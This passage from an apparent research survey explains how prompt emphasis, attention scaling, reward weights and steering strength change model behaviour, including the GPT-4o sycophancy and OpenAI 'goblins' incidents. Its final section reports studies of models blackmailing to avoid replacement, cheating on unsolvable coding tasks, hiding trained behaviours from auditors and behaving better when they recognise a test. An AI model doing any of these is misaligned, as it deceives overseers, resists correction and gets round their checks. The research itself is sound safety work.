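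In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested capitals by changing only the case of letters in a prompt. They located the answer to a question within the prompt and wrote it in capitals, ordinary letters or alternating case, such as "cOrReCt". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, putting the answer in capitals and everything else in lowercase raised the share of attention on the answer by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating case raised attention even more, by up to 2.77 points, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points, and by up to 13.96 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. More attention to a passage therefore didn't guarantee that the model used it better.

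Emphasis also depended on contrast. When the whole prompt was in capitals, the answer gained 1.16 points of attention, about half as much as when only the answer was in capitals. If an operator capitalizes every rule in a system prompt, each one probably stands out less than it would if it were the only one capitalized.

The gains in accuracy don't show what an ordinary user would get, because the experimenters capitalized the correct answer, which an ordinary user doesn't know. The experiment also tested emphasis on information, not on instructions. In the two text models that reasoned before answering, accuracy usually changed by less than half a point. Many current models reason this way, so capitals may affect them less, although two small models are weak evidence for that.

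Emphasizing instructions had equally inconsistent effects, so an operator can't be sure whether it will make a model follow them more or less often. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, put asterisks around the instructions in IFEval, a benchmark of rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The asterisks raised the share of prompts on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed every rule from 73.5% to 75.3%, but lowered accuracy by about two points in three Qwen2.5 models. Quotation marks lowered accuracy slightly in Llama-3.1-8B and also lowered it in all four of the smaller and larger comparison models.

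### Turning up attention directly

Someone with access to a model's internals can increase attention to an instruction without changing the text. Kang and Kim did this by multiplying the instruction's keys, the vectors that the model compares with its current state to compute attention scores, by a number α. The effect was more on-or-off than gradual. As α increased, the change in the model's internal representations reached its maximum almost at once, and further increases had little effect. Accuracy on IFEval stayed about the same from α = 10 to α = 100,000.

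The softmax makes this unsurprising. Suppose an instruction token and one other token both have a score of 1, so each gets half of the attention. Multiplying the instruction's key by α multiplies its score by α:

| α | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the instruction token | 50% | 73% | 98% | 99.99% |

Beyond about 5, almost no attention is left to move. (If the token's original score is negative, multiplying it has the reverse effect and pushes attention away from the instruction.)

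Kang and Kim found a more gradual control by varying the number of layers where they applied the scaling. The internal change grew smoothly as they added layers, but accuracy on IFEval improved slightly with one or two scaled layers and fell steeply with many more. A control can therefore change the model's internals smoothly and still improve behavior at low settings but worsen it at high ones.

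Too much attention to an instruction also leaves too little for the task. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct school math problems and required answers in a strict data format. They compared asterisks with their own method, DIRECTER, and with two earlier methods of shifting attention, PASTA and SpotLight, at their recommended settings.

| Method | Followed the format | Solved the problem |
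|---|---|---|
| No emphasis | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Asterisks | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| PASTA | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| SpotLight | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |

PASTA and SpotLight followed the format nearly perfectly but lost roughly half the correct answers. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to both, since Kang and Kim prepared PASTA with far fewer examples than its designers suggest and had to rebuild SpotLight from its description. With weaker settings, PASTA solved 62.7% of the problems and SpotLight solved 78.7%, and both still followed the format at least 95% of the time.

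DIRECTER avoids the damage by checking each token. It first scales every layer, then accepts the altered model's top token if the unaltered model gives that token at least half the probability of its own top token. Otherwise it halves the number of scaled layers and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the unaltered model's prediction. This limits how far each step can depart from the model's normal behavior, but it doesn't let an operator set a particular amount of compliance.

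Adding a small amount to the attention scores, instead of multiplying them, may allow finer control. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a test of this method with the instruction to answer only in French. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct kept to French throughout 25 of 32 conversations without a boost, 27 with a weak boost, and 29 with a stronger one. The number rose with the boost, as expected, but with so few conversations the differences could easily be due to chance.

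When the researchers forced the model to write a single very long reply, the boost also raised the share of replies that discussed the instruction itself in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended, and in the conversations the extra discussion came mostly in the first reply. An operator who uses the boost to make the model follow a rule more reliably may therefore also find that the model talks about the rule more.

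### Named levels

A menu with the options More, Default and Less has a practical advantage over intensity words, even though it looks even less precise: it has so few settings that someone can measure all of them. A developer could publish the average warmth at each level and how much it varies across conversations, which would make the menu a calibrated control.

OpenAI's help page gives no such figures for its personality menus. Reasoning effort levels, such as low and high, have the same limitation for most behaviors. They rank how much a model reasons, so any effect on accuracy, length or the variety of answers has to be measured separately. "High" in one model also may not match "high" in another, just as Zhou and colleagues found that the same phrase produced different intensities in different models.

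### A few lines with a large effect

The operator of a widely used chatbot can also misjudge the effect of an instruction that doesn't specify an amount. On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X and praised Hitler. xAI apologized on July 12 and blamed a code change, active for 16 hours, that had added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. It said the underlying language model was not the cause.

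According to the apology, xAI ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible and identified a few lines that told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. These experiments are better evidence than a guess based on timing, but xAI didn't report the rates of harmful replies with and without each line, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

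Journalists and other observers had suspected a different line, one in xAI's public system prompt. It told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on the day of the incident, which made the suspicion plausible. But the apology did not include it among the causes, and a deletion during an emergency doesn't show that the line was responsible.

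If xAI's explanation is right, the size of the effect was especially hard to predict because the prompt told the model to reflect the tone of other posts. That instruction would have had little effect in a reply to a friendly post and a large effect in a reply to an extremist one, so a test on ordinary posts could have missed the danger.

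## What happens when a training reward is made larger or smaller?

Steering, temperature and prompts don't change the trained model, but changing a training reward produces a different one. The developer usually has to pay for a training run before seeing how far behavior has moved. A simple formula relates the size of the reward to the result, but real training departs from it in several ways.

### Reward, penalty and the ideal result

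Training starts from a reference model, which can already follow instructions. If training did nothing but maximize the reward, the model would end up giving its highest-scoring response to every prompt, however strange that response was. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, give the standard version, in which training looks for the model π that maximizes

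average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y that the new model writes. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. β is the penalty per unit of KL divergence.

For each prompt, the best possible solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form back to statistical physics, where it is known as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

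The reward appears only in the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the flattering one earns 1 more point of reward than the frank one. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. Doubling the rewards raises this factor to exp(2/0.5), or about 55.

| Reward multiplied by | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
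|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery that starts at 10% | 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% | 98% |

This is the log-odds rule again, and it holds exactly when there are two responses. With more responses, the formula has the same form as the steering formula in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, with the reward replacing M and 1/β replacing the steering coefficient. So as the reward is scaled up, a response with a fairly high reward can become more common at first, then rarer as a response with an even higher reward displaces it.

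To predict a result from the formula, the developer has to know the reward gap between flattering and frank replies, which differs from prompt to prompt. A learned reward model's scores also have no natural unit.

### Why real training gives a different result

The formula describes training that has run to completion, but developers usually stop sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) tried several sizes of KL penalty and found that a penalty affected the quality of responses in much the same way as stopping early. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The number of steps is therefore a control setting too. A developer who doubles a reward but trains for half as long may get less of the behavior.

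The training algorithm can also cancel the size of the reward. Adam, a common training algorithm, divides each update by a running estimate of how large recent updates would have been without this division. Gao and colleagues point out that, for this reason, rescaling the reward probably made no difference in their reinforcement learning runs, most of which had no explicit KL penalty. With an explicit penalty, a larger reward still counts for more relative to the penalty.

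A network can't represent every possible set of probabilities. If ten correct answers to a question earn the same reward, the formula keeps them in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network often can't achieve this. If β is small, training then favors any gain in correctness over staying near the reference model, and the network tends to end up repeating a few correct answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes part of the problem to the target distribution itself, which can concentrate on a few answers when β is low, even if the network could represent it exactly. Either way, a developer who lowers β to get more of a behavior may also get less variety.

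### When doubling the reward does nothing

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the scale of the reward on purpose. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm converts each reward rᵢ into an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four responses earn 0, 0, 1 and 1, their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If the developer doubles the rewards to 0, 0, 2 and 2, the advantages stay the same.

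Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with groups of two, the final model depends on the order of the rewards but not their size, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 100. GRPO's final model does not follow the exp(r/β) formula. When a question has two possible answers and the groups are very large, they derive a minimum probability for the better answer that depends on β but not on the size of the reward.

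Some variants subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives Dr. GRPO and the method behind DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples. The advantages in these variants keep the scale of the reward, so whether doubling a reward matters can depend on whether the training code includes that division.

### Several rewards at once

With several rewards, the developer usually multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation cancels a change that scales all the weights by the same factor, but it doesn't cancel a change in their ratio.

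Even the ratio of two rewards' weights is a poor guide to their relative influence. Suppose a correctness reward is 1 for half of the responses and 0 for the rest, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.5, and a style score has a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights, style varies ten times as much and largely determines which responses score above average. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports this problem in training image generators, and describes the weights as "extremely hard to tune" when one reward varies much more than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues propose GDPO, which standardizes each reward separately before applying the weights.

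That removes the difference in spread, but some rewards are also easier to earn than others. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, 85.6% of its answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, exceeded that limit. With the two rewards weighted equally, training cut this to 2.1% under GRPO and 0.2% under GDPO, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% under GRPO and 53.1% under GDPO.

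A developer who wants to loosen a length limit might give the length reward less weight. When the researchers cut its weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the second cut didn't consistently loosen the limit further. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25. This is probably because short answers are easy to produce. In a smaller model trained the same way, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps. Once every response in a group is short enough, they all earn the same length reward, and its weight no longer affects which of them training favors.

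Changing the rule for the length reward worked better than changing its weight. The researchers gave the reward only to answers that were correct. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit. Under this rule, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily loosened the limit, so at least the direction of the weight's effect had become predictable.

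A developer can also specify the desired result and let an algorithm find the weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this during generation instead of training, using a safety constraint to calculate how much weight to give safety relative to reward.

### Over-optimization

So far we have assumed that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. In practice it is a proxy, such as a model's prediction of what people would prefer, and optimizing harder for a proxy eventually leads the AI to exploit the proxy's errors. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

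*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three responses. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model writes them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score for something irrelevant. Suppose only the third response has the irrelevant feature, so that the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the worst response has the highest. The formula gives these results as β shrinks:

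| β | No training | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average measured reward | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Average true quality | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Share of the worst response | 2% | 5% | 9% | 23% | 69% |

Mild training helps because it mostly moves probability from the second response to the first, but stronger training moves it to the third. The measured reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see what looked like steady progress.

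Gao and colleagues measured this curve in language models. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two responses the gold model would score higher. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

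They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favorite. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy (b has nothing to do with the penalty β). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b. At twice that distance, the model is back to the quality it started with. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more gradually.

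Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results up to 60,000. A developer can therefore forecast over-optimization after measuring part of the curve. But the curve's horizontal axis is KL divergence, which the developer learns only by training. KL divergences also aren't comparable across methods, since reinforcement learning needed a much larger one than best-of-n to reach a similar result.

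Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equaled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy and never fall. The errors have to be largest in the responses that optimization favors, like the third response in the table. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point with a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount, which does no harm because it still ranks the responses correctly. Depending on the proxy, quality can rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

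Later studies found the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons helps, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the improvement leveled off after about three rounds.

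Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a newer kind of reward in *Rubric Dropout*, in which a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions using a weaker judge, and every 20 steps a stronger judge from another company graded the model on a separate medical test. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In a second run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias couldn't explain why its score fell while the weaker judge's score rose.

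Yang and colleagues used GRPO, so shrinking the whole reward would not have helped. Instead, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, which made it harder for the model to gain from any one of them. The science score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak. The peaks were about as high as before, so a developer who could afford the stronger judge would have gotten most of the benefit by stopping at the right step.

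How far it is safe to push depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K beyond the logarithm can't raise the limit, and may only give the model more room to exploit the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons raise the limit slowly. If p is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 40%.

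The experiments with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters fit this rule well, but for the smallest proxy a logarithm fit almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. They also involved selecting or reweighting finished responses instead of training a model on the reward, so the rule still needs to be tested in full training.

### GPT-4o and a reward for pleasing users

These problems combined in the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI, a model's behavior after training depends on the set of reward signals and "their relative weighting." The company tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. This update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data.

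Adding a new reward can weaken an old one's effect even if the old reward itself is unchanged. Suppose flattering and frank replies start out equally common and β is 0.5. The main reward scores the frank reply 1 point higher, and users' ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. With all the weight on the main reward, the formula gives 12% flattery. Moving a fifth of the weight to users' ratings raises this to 31%, and moving two fifths raises it to 60%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights or said how much each change contributed.

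The ratings were also an imperfect proxy, because people may like a flattering answer and be worse off for it later. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI misjudged both the size of the change and its side effects. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so they could not have shown how large the problem was. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the evaluations and the trial and released it. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a launch.

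### The goblins

In the second case, the misjudgment was about how far a reward's effects would spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for playing that part well. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which made these mentions nearly 80 times as common per response as in other replies. OpenAI audited its training data and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

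OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without them. We would expect roughly this if training had added the same amount to the words' log-odds in every context, because adding a constant to a rare word's log-odds multiplies its frequency by a constant. If a word goes from 1 in 100 replies to 2 in 100 under one personality, it might go from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 elsewhere, which is easy to miss in a test.

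Later training then reinforced the habit, because OpenAI reused some of the models' own outputs as examples. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

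The creature words were a side effect, and their spread was an error of scope. Size matters less here because OpenAI never intended to encourage goblins at all. The audit is good evidence that the reward favored creature words, but a figure like 76.2% measures how consistently it did so, not how strongly. The Nerdy instructions also asked for playful language, which explains some of the words' concentration in that personality.

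### Changing the strength after training

A developer who finds that training went too far would normally have to train again with a different β. Liu, Guo and colleagues found a way to estimate the result without doing so, called decoding-time realignment. It follows from the formula at the start. If one trained model has multiplied each response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from Z, then raising that factor to the power λ gives the model that training with β/λ would have produced:

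π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π(y) / π_ref(y))^λ

In practice, the program runs the reference model and the trained model side by side and mixes their logits at every token:

mixed logits = λ × trained logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits

The mixture is the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Setting λ = 2 imitates training with twice the reward, and λ = 0.5 with half. The mixture is only approximate for whole responses because the rescaling at each token depends on the text so far, as it does with temperature. Using the mixture also doubles the time and memory needed to write a reply.

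Liu, Guo and colleagues tested this approximation by comparing the mixtures with models they had retrained. One test rewarded summaries of the right length, and another rewarded Reddit post summaries that people would prefer. The mixtures performed similarly to the retrained models in both tests, and in the second they did so even when λ was well above 1.

λ is therefore a reasonably calibrated control over β, but not over behavior. The researchers asked a mixture of two Zephyr-7b models how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave instructions. At 1/6 it declined to condone crime but offered a general overview, at 1 it warned against the idea, and at 10 its warning began to fall apart into run-together words. Nothing about the number 1/6 would have told an operator to expect a disclaimer followed by an overview.

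In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured part of a response curve. They started with a small reasoning model and a version of it that further training had made more concise. For other values of λ, they briefly trained new models to imitate a mixture of the two. The table shows how much the number of tokens fell across three mathematics tests, and the accuracy on one of them, the 30-problem AIME 2024.

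| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in tokens | 0% | 17% | 34% | 37% | 42% | 48% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 30.0% | 38.3% | 37.5% | 41.3% | 37.5% | 31.3% | 29.6% |

For λ between 0 and 1, the reduction is almost proportional to λ. At λ = 2 it was 42%, compared with the 68% expected from that trend, and raising λ from 5 to 10 added only 3 percentage points.

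Zhu and colleagues also built a version that needs only one model, with an extra trained layer that the operator can blend in while the model is running. When they used it to move between long and short reasoning, most of the change came around λ = 0.5, so the shift was more abrupt than gradual.

Side effects can grow with λ too. Zhu and colleagues trained the extra layer on AI-generated preferences between single replies, then tested it in two-turn conversations. In Qwen2.5-7B, increasing λ from 0 to 2 raised the first reply's score from 7.43 to 8.51 out of 10 but lowered the second reply's from 7.01 to 5.58. They attribute the drop to the lack of longer conversations in the training data. In the other three models they tested, second replies scored higher at λ = 2 than at 0, although they describe the decline as general.

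One advantage of this kind of strength parameter over a steering coefficient is that it has a natural setting. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares small trained add-ons that make a model refuse harmful requests with a steering vector for refusal. The natural setting for the add-ons is 1, the strength at which the researchers trained them. The steering vector has no such setting, so the researchers had to try a range of coefficients before settling on 0.3.

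The developer can measure flattery at strengths of 0 and 1 before anyone adjusts the control, which gives two points on the response curve. Measuring the points in between requires only generating more replies, whereas changing the reward would require a training run for each. Points beyond 1 also need measuring, because the effect may level off. In *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025), a model trained to make images that are hard to compress had a compression ratio of 1.35 at a strength of 1, and no higher setting raised it above 1.43.

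## How do safety researchers choose a steering strength, and does the choice change their findings?

A company that steers its chatbot can adjust the steering strength until the replies look right. Safety researchers usually steer a model because they don't know how it would behave, so they have no right answer to guide the adjustment.

Some researchers steer a model to test whether an internal feature causes a behavior. A feature that is active whenever a model flatters someone might only accompany flattery, but if adding it produces more flattery, it is at least one of the causes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* validates its vectors for sycophancy and other traits this way. Other researchers steer to bring out behavior that a model hides, or to see how a model acts when it does not represent its situation as a test. Almost any strength that leaves the text coherent will do for testing causes,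 but the other two uses depend much more on the strength chosen.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of emotions affect its behavior. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token on. The vector for an emotion is the average for its stories minus the average across all the emotions. They also removed from these vectors the directions in which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text, since those probably had little to do with emotion.

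The researchers state steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the activations at the same layer. In one experiment, they asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and steered it at a strength of 0.5 while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over some alternative half the time would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

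Another experiment tested blackmail. The model played an email assistant at a fictional company, where the emails showed that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early snapshot of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone in these tests.

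*Anthropic Found the Knob Behind You Are Absolutely Right* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives the steered rates but describes both settings only as "high". *Gemotions*, an informal replication on Gemma4-31B, steered one layer at a coefficient of 0.05.

| Steering | Early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 89% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 82% |

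The effects in Claude and Gemma go in the same direction but differ greatly in size. *Gemotions* points out that a baseline of 86% leaves little room for an increase, but this explains only part of the difference. In Claude, "desperate" raised the log-odds of blackmail by 2.2, and the same increase would have taken Gemma from 86% to 98%. Gemma's rate also had plenty of room to fall, but "calm" lowered it by only four points. If each condition had 100 runs, the changes from the baseline could be due to chance. The replication therefore weakly supports the direction of the effects but not their size.

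Testing only one steering strength can mislead researchers even about the direction of an effect. Moderate steering with the anger vector increased blackmail, but with strong steering, the model instead told the entire company about the executive's affair, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who tried only the strong setting and counted blackmail could have wrongly concluded that anger makes the model safer.

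Anthropic found similar effects on cheating in programming tasks that had no legitimate solution, and plotted the cheating rate against steering strength. The blog post reports that steering toward "desperate" raised the rate from about 5% to about 70%. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, but the model's reasoning then included outbursts in capital letters, whereas with "desperate" it was sometimes composed and methodical. The two settings could therefore produce similar cheating rates, even though a person reading the transcripts would catch the cheating more easily when it came with outbursts.

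### Getting a model to reveal a hidden behavior

Researchers can measure whether steering exposes a hidden behavior only if they already know what the behavior is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit to it.

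The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as an investigator, questioning each version and making ten guesses about that version's behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each version with each of several extra tools. One tool showed it both an ordinary reply to every question and a reply steered toward honesty by adding a vector to every token at layer 40.

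Honesty steering lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%, from 35.5% with ordinary chat alone. The steered models often admitted to misbehavior they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. Another steering vector, made from opening words that elicit confessions, was among the most useful tools that relied on the models' internals.

A steering strength that produces more confessions can be less useful if it also produces more false ones. Suppose a strong setting makes a model confess 80% of the time to a behavior it has, and 60% of the time to any given behavior it doesn't have. A confession then multiplies the odds that the behavior is real by only 80/60, or about 1.3. If a weaker setting lowers those rates to 40% and 5%, the investigator gets half as many true confessions, but each confession multiplies the odds by 8.

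Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models. They used quick checks of whether a tool's output was informative about the real behavior, because full investigations were too resource-intensive to repeat for every design. But some tools that produced useful evidence didn't help the investigator, which either failed to use them or couldn't separate the evidence from the noise. A coefficient that looks best on a quick check may therefore not be best in an investigation.

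Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, got a much better result from honesty steering on the same benchmark. They made their vector from scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and either admitted or concealed it. Instead of adding the same amount to every token, they first measured each token's position along the honesty direction:

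ρ = h · v̂

Here v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length 1. A classifier supplied a boundary m between typical honest and dishonest positions. They left tokens above the boundary alone. For tokens below it, they used one of two rules:

- Target: move the token to μ₊ + ασ₊, where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest positions.
- Mirror: add 2α(m − ρ), which at α = 1 reflects the token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

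Under the mirror rule with α = 1 and a boundary at 0, a token's activation at −1 moves to 1, and one at −4 moves to 4. The same α therefore moves a very dishonest activation farther than a slightly dishonest one.

Herbster and colleagues chose the layer, the coefficient and which tokens to steer by maximizing the judge's honesty score while keeping coherence at or above 90% of its normal level. A fixed coefficient matched the two new rules at its best setting, but its performance fell sharply with small changes in the layer or the coefficient. Two groups using a fixed coefficient could therefore reach different conclusions about the same vector if one chose a slightly worse setting.

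On the AuditBench models trained on documents, the new rules allowed an investigator to discover the hidden behavior about 80% to 90% of the time. Herbster and colleagues put the original honesty tool at about 40% on the same models. (Sheshadri and colleagues' own numbers imply that it was lower, at about 29%, for one of the two groups of these models.)

This large improvement doesn't measure the effect of steering strength alone, because the training examples and the steering rule also changed. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of their advantage over earlier honesty steering to better examples and a more careful choice of layer. The models trained on documents are also easier. Sheshadri and colleagues had already reached 83% to 87% on them without steering, by having a second AI write many passages for the model to continue.

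### Steering a model that can recognize a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which would make the test results misleadingly good. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and some try to suppress it by steering. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes such experiments in honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, and in longer simulated conversations.

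*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes tests in which Anthropic's researchers steered a model with features related to evaluation and with vectors made from contrasts such as fictional versus real scenarios. The steered model mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and it sometimes gave more misaligned responses. If the vectors affected only evaluation awareness, the unsteered tests had made the model look more aligned than it was.

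Later results vary by behavior and model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behavior. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that the effects varied between models, and that steering Qwen3 toward unawareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks.

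Researchers need to know how a model behaves outside tests to judge whether the steering was strong enough. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model on documents saying that it uses type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in real use. This let them check whether steering during an evaluation made the model write code as it would in real use, and it did.

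*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how researchers can choose a strength. The model produced a particular marker in 98.2% of its answers to benchmark questions but 4.4% of its replies to ordinary chat messages. The researchers steered six layers at a time, trying eleven groups of layers and three strengths (4%, 8% and 12% of the median activation length). From the 33 combinations, they kept the one that changed the marker rate most without moving accuracy on the benchmark questions by more than five points.

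For one vector, the best strength was 8% in both directions, though at different layers. Steering toward real use lowered the marker rate on benchmark questions from 98.2% to 76.0%, and steering toward evaluation raised it on chat messages from 4.4% to 23.6%. Even with the best of 33 combinations, the model still responded to most benchmark questions as it would in a test. The researchers could steer more strongly, but they had to reject any setting that reduced accuracy too much.

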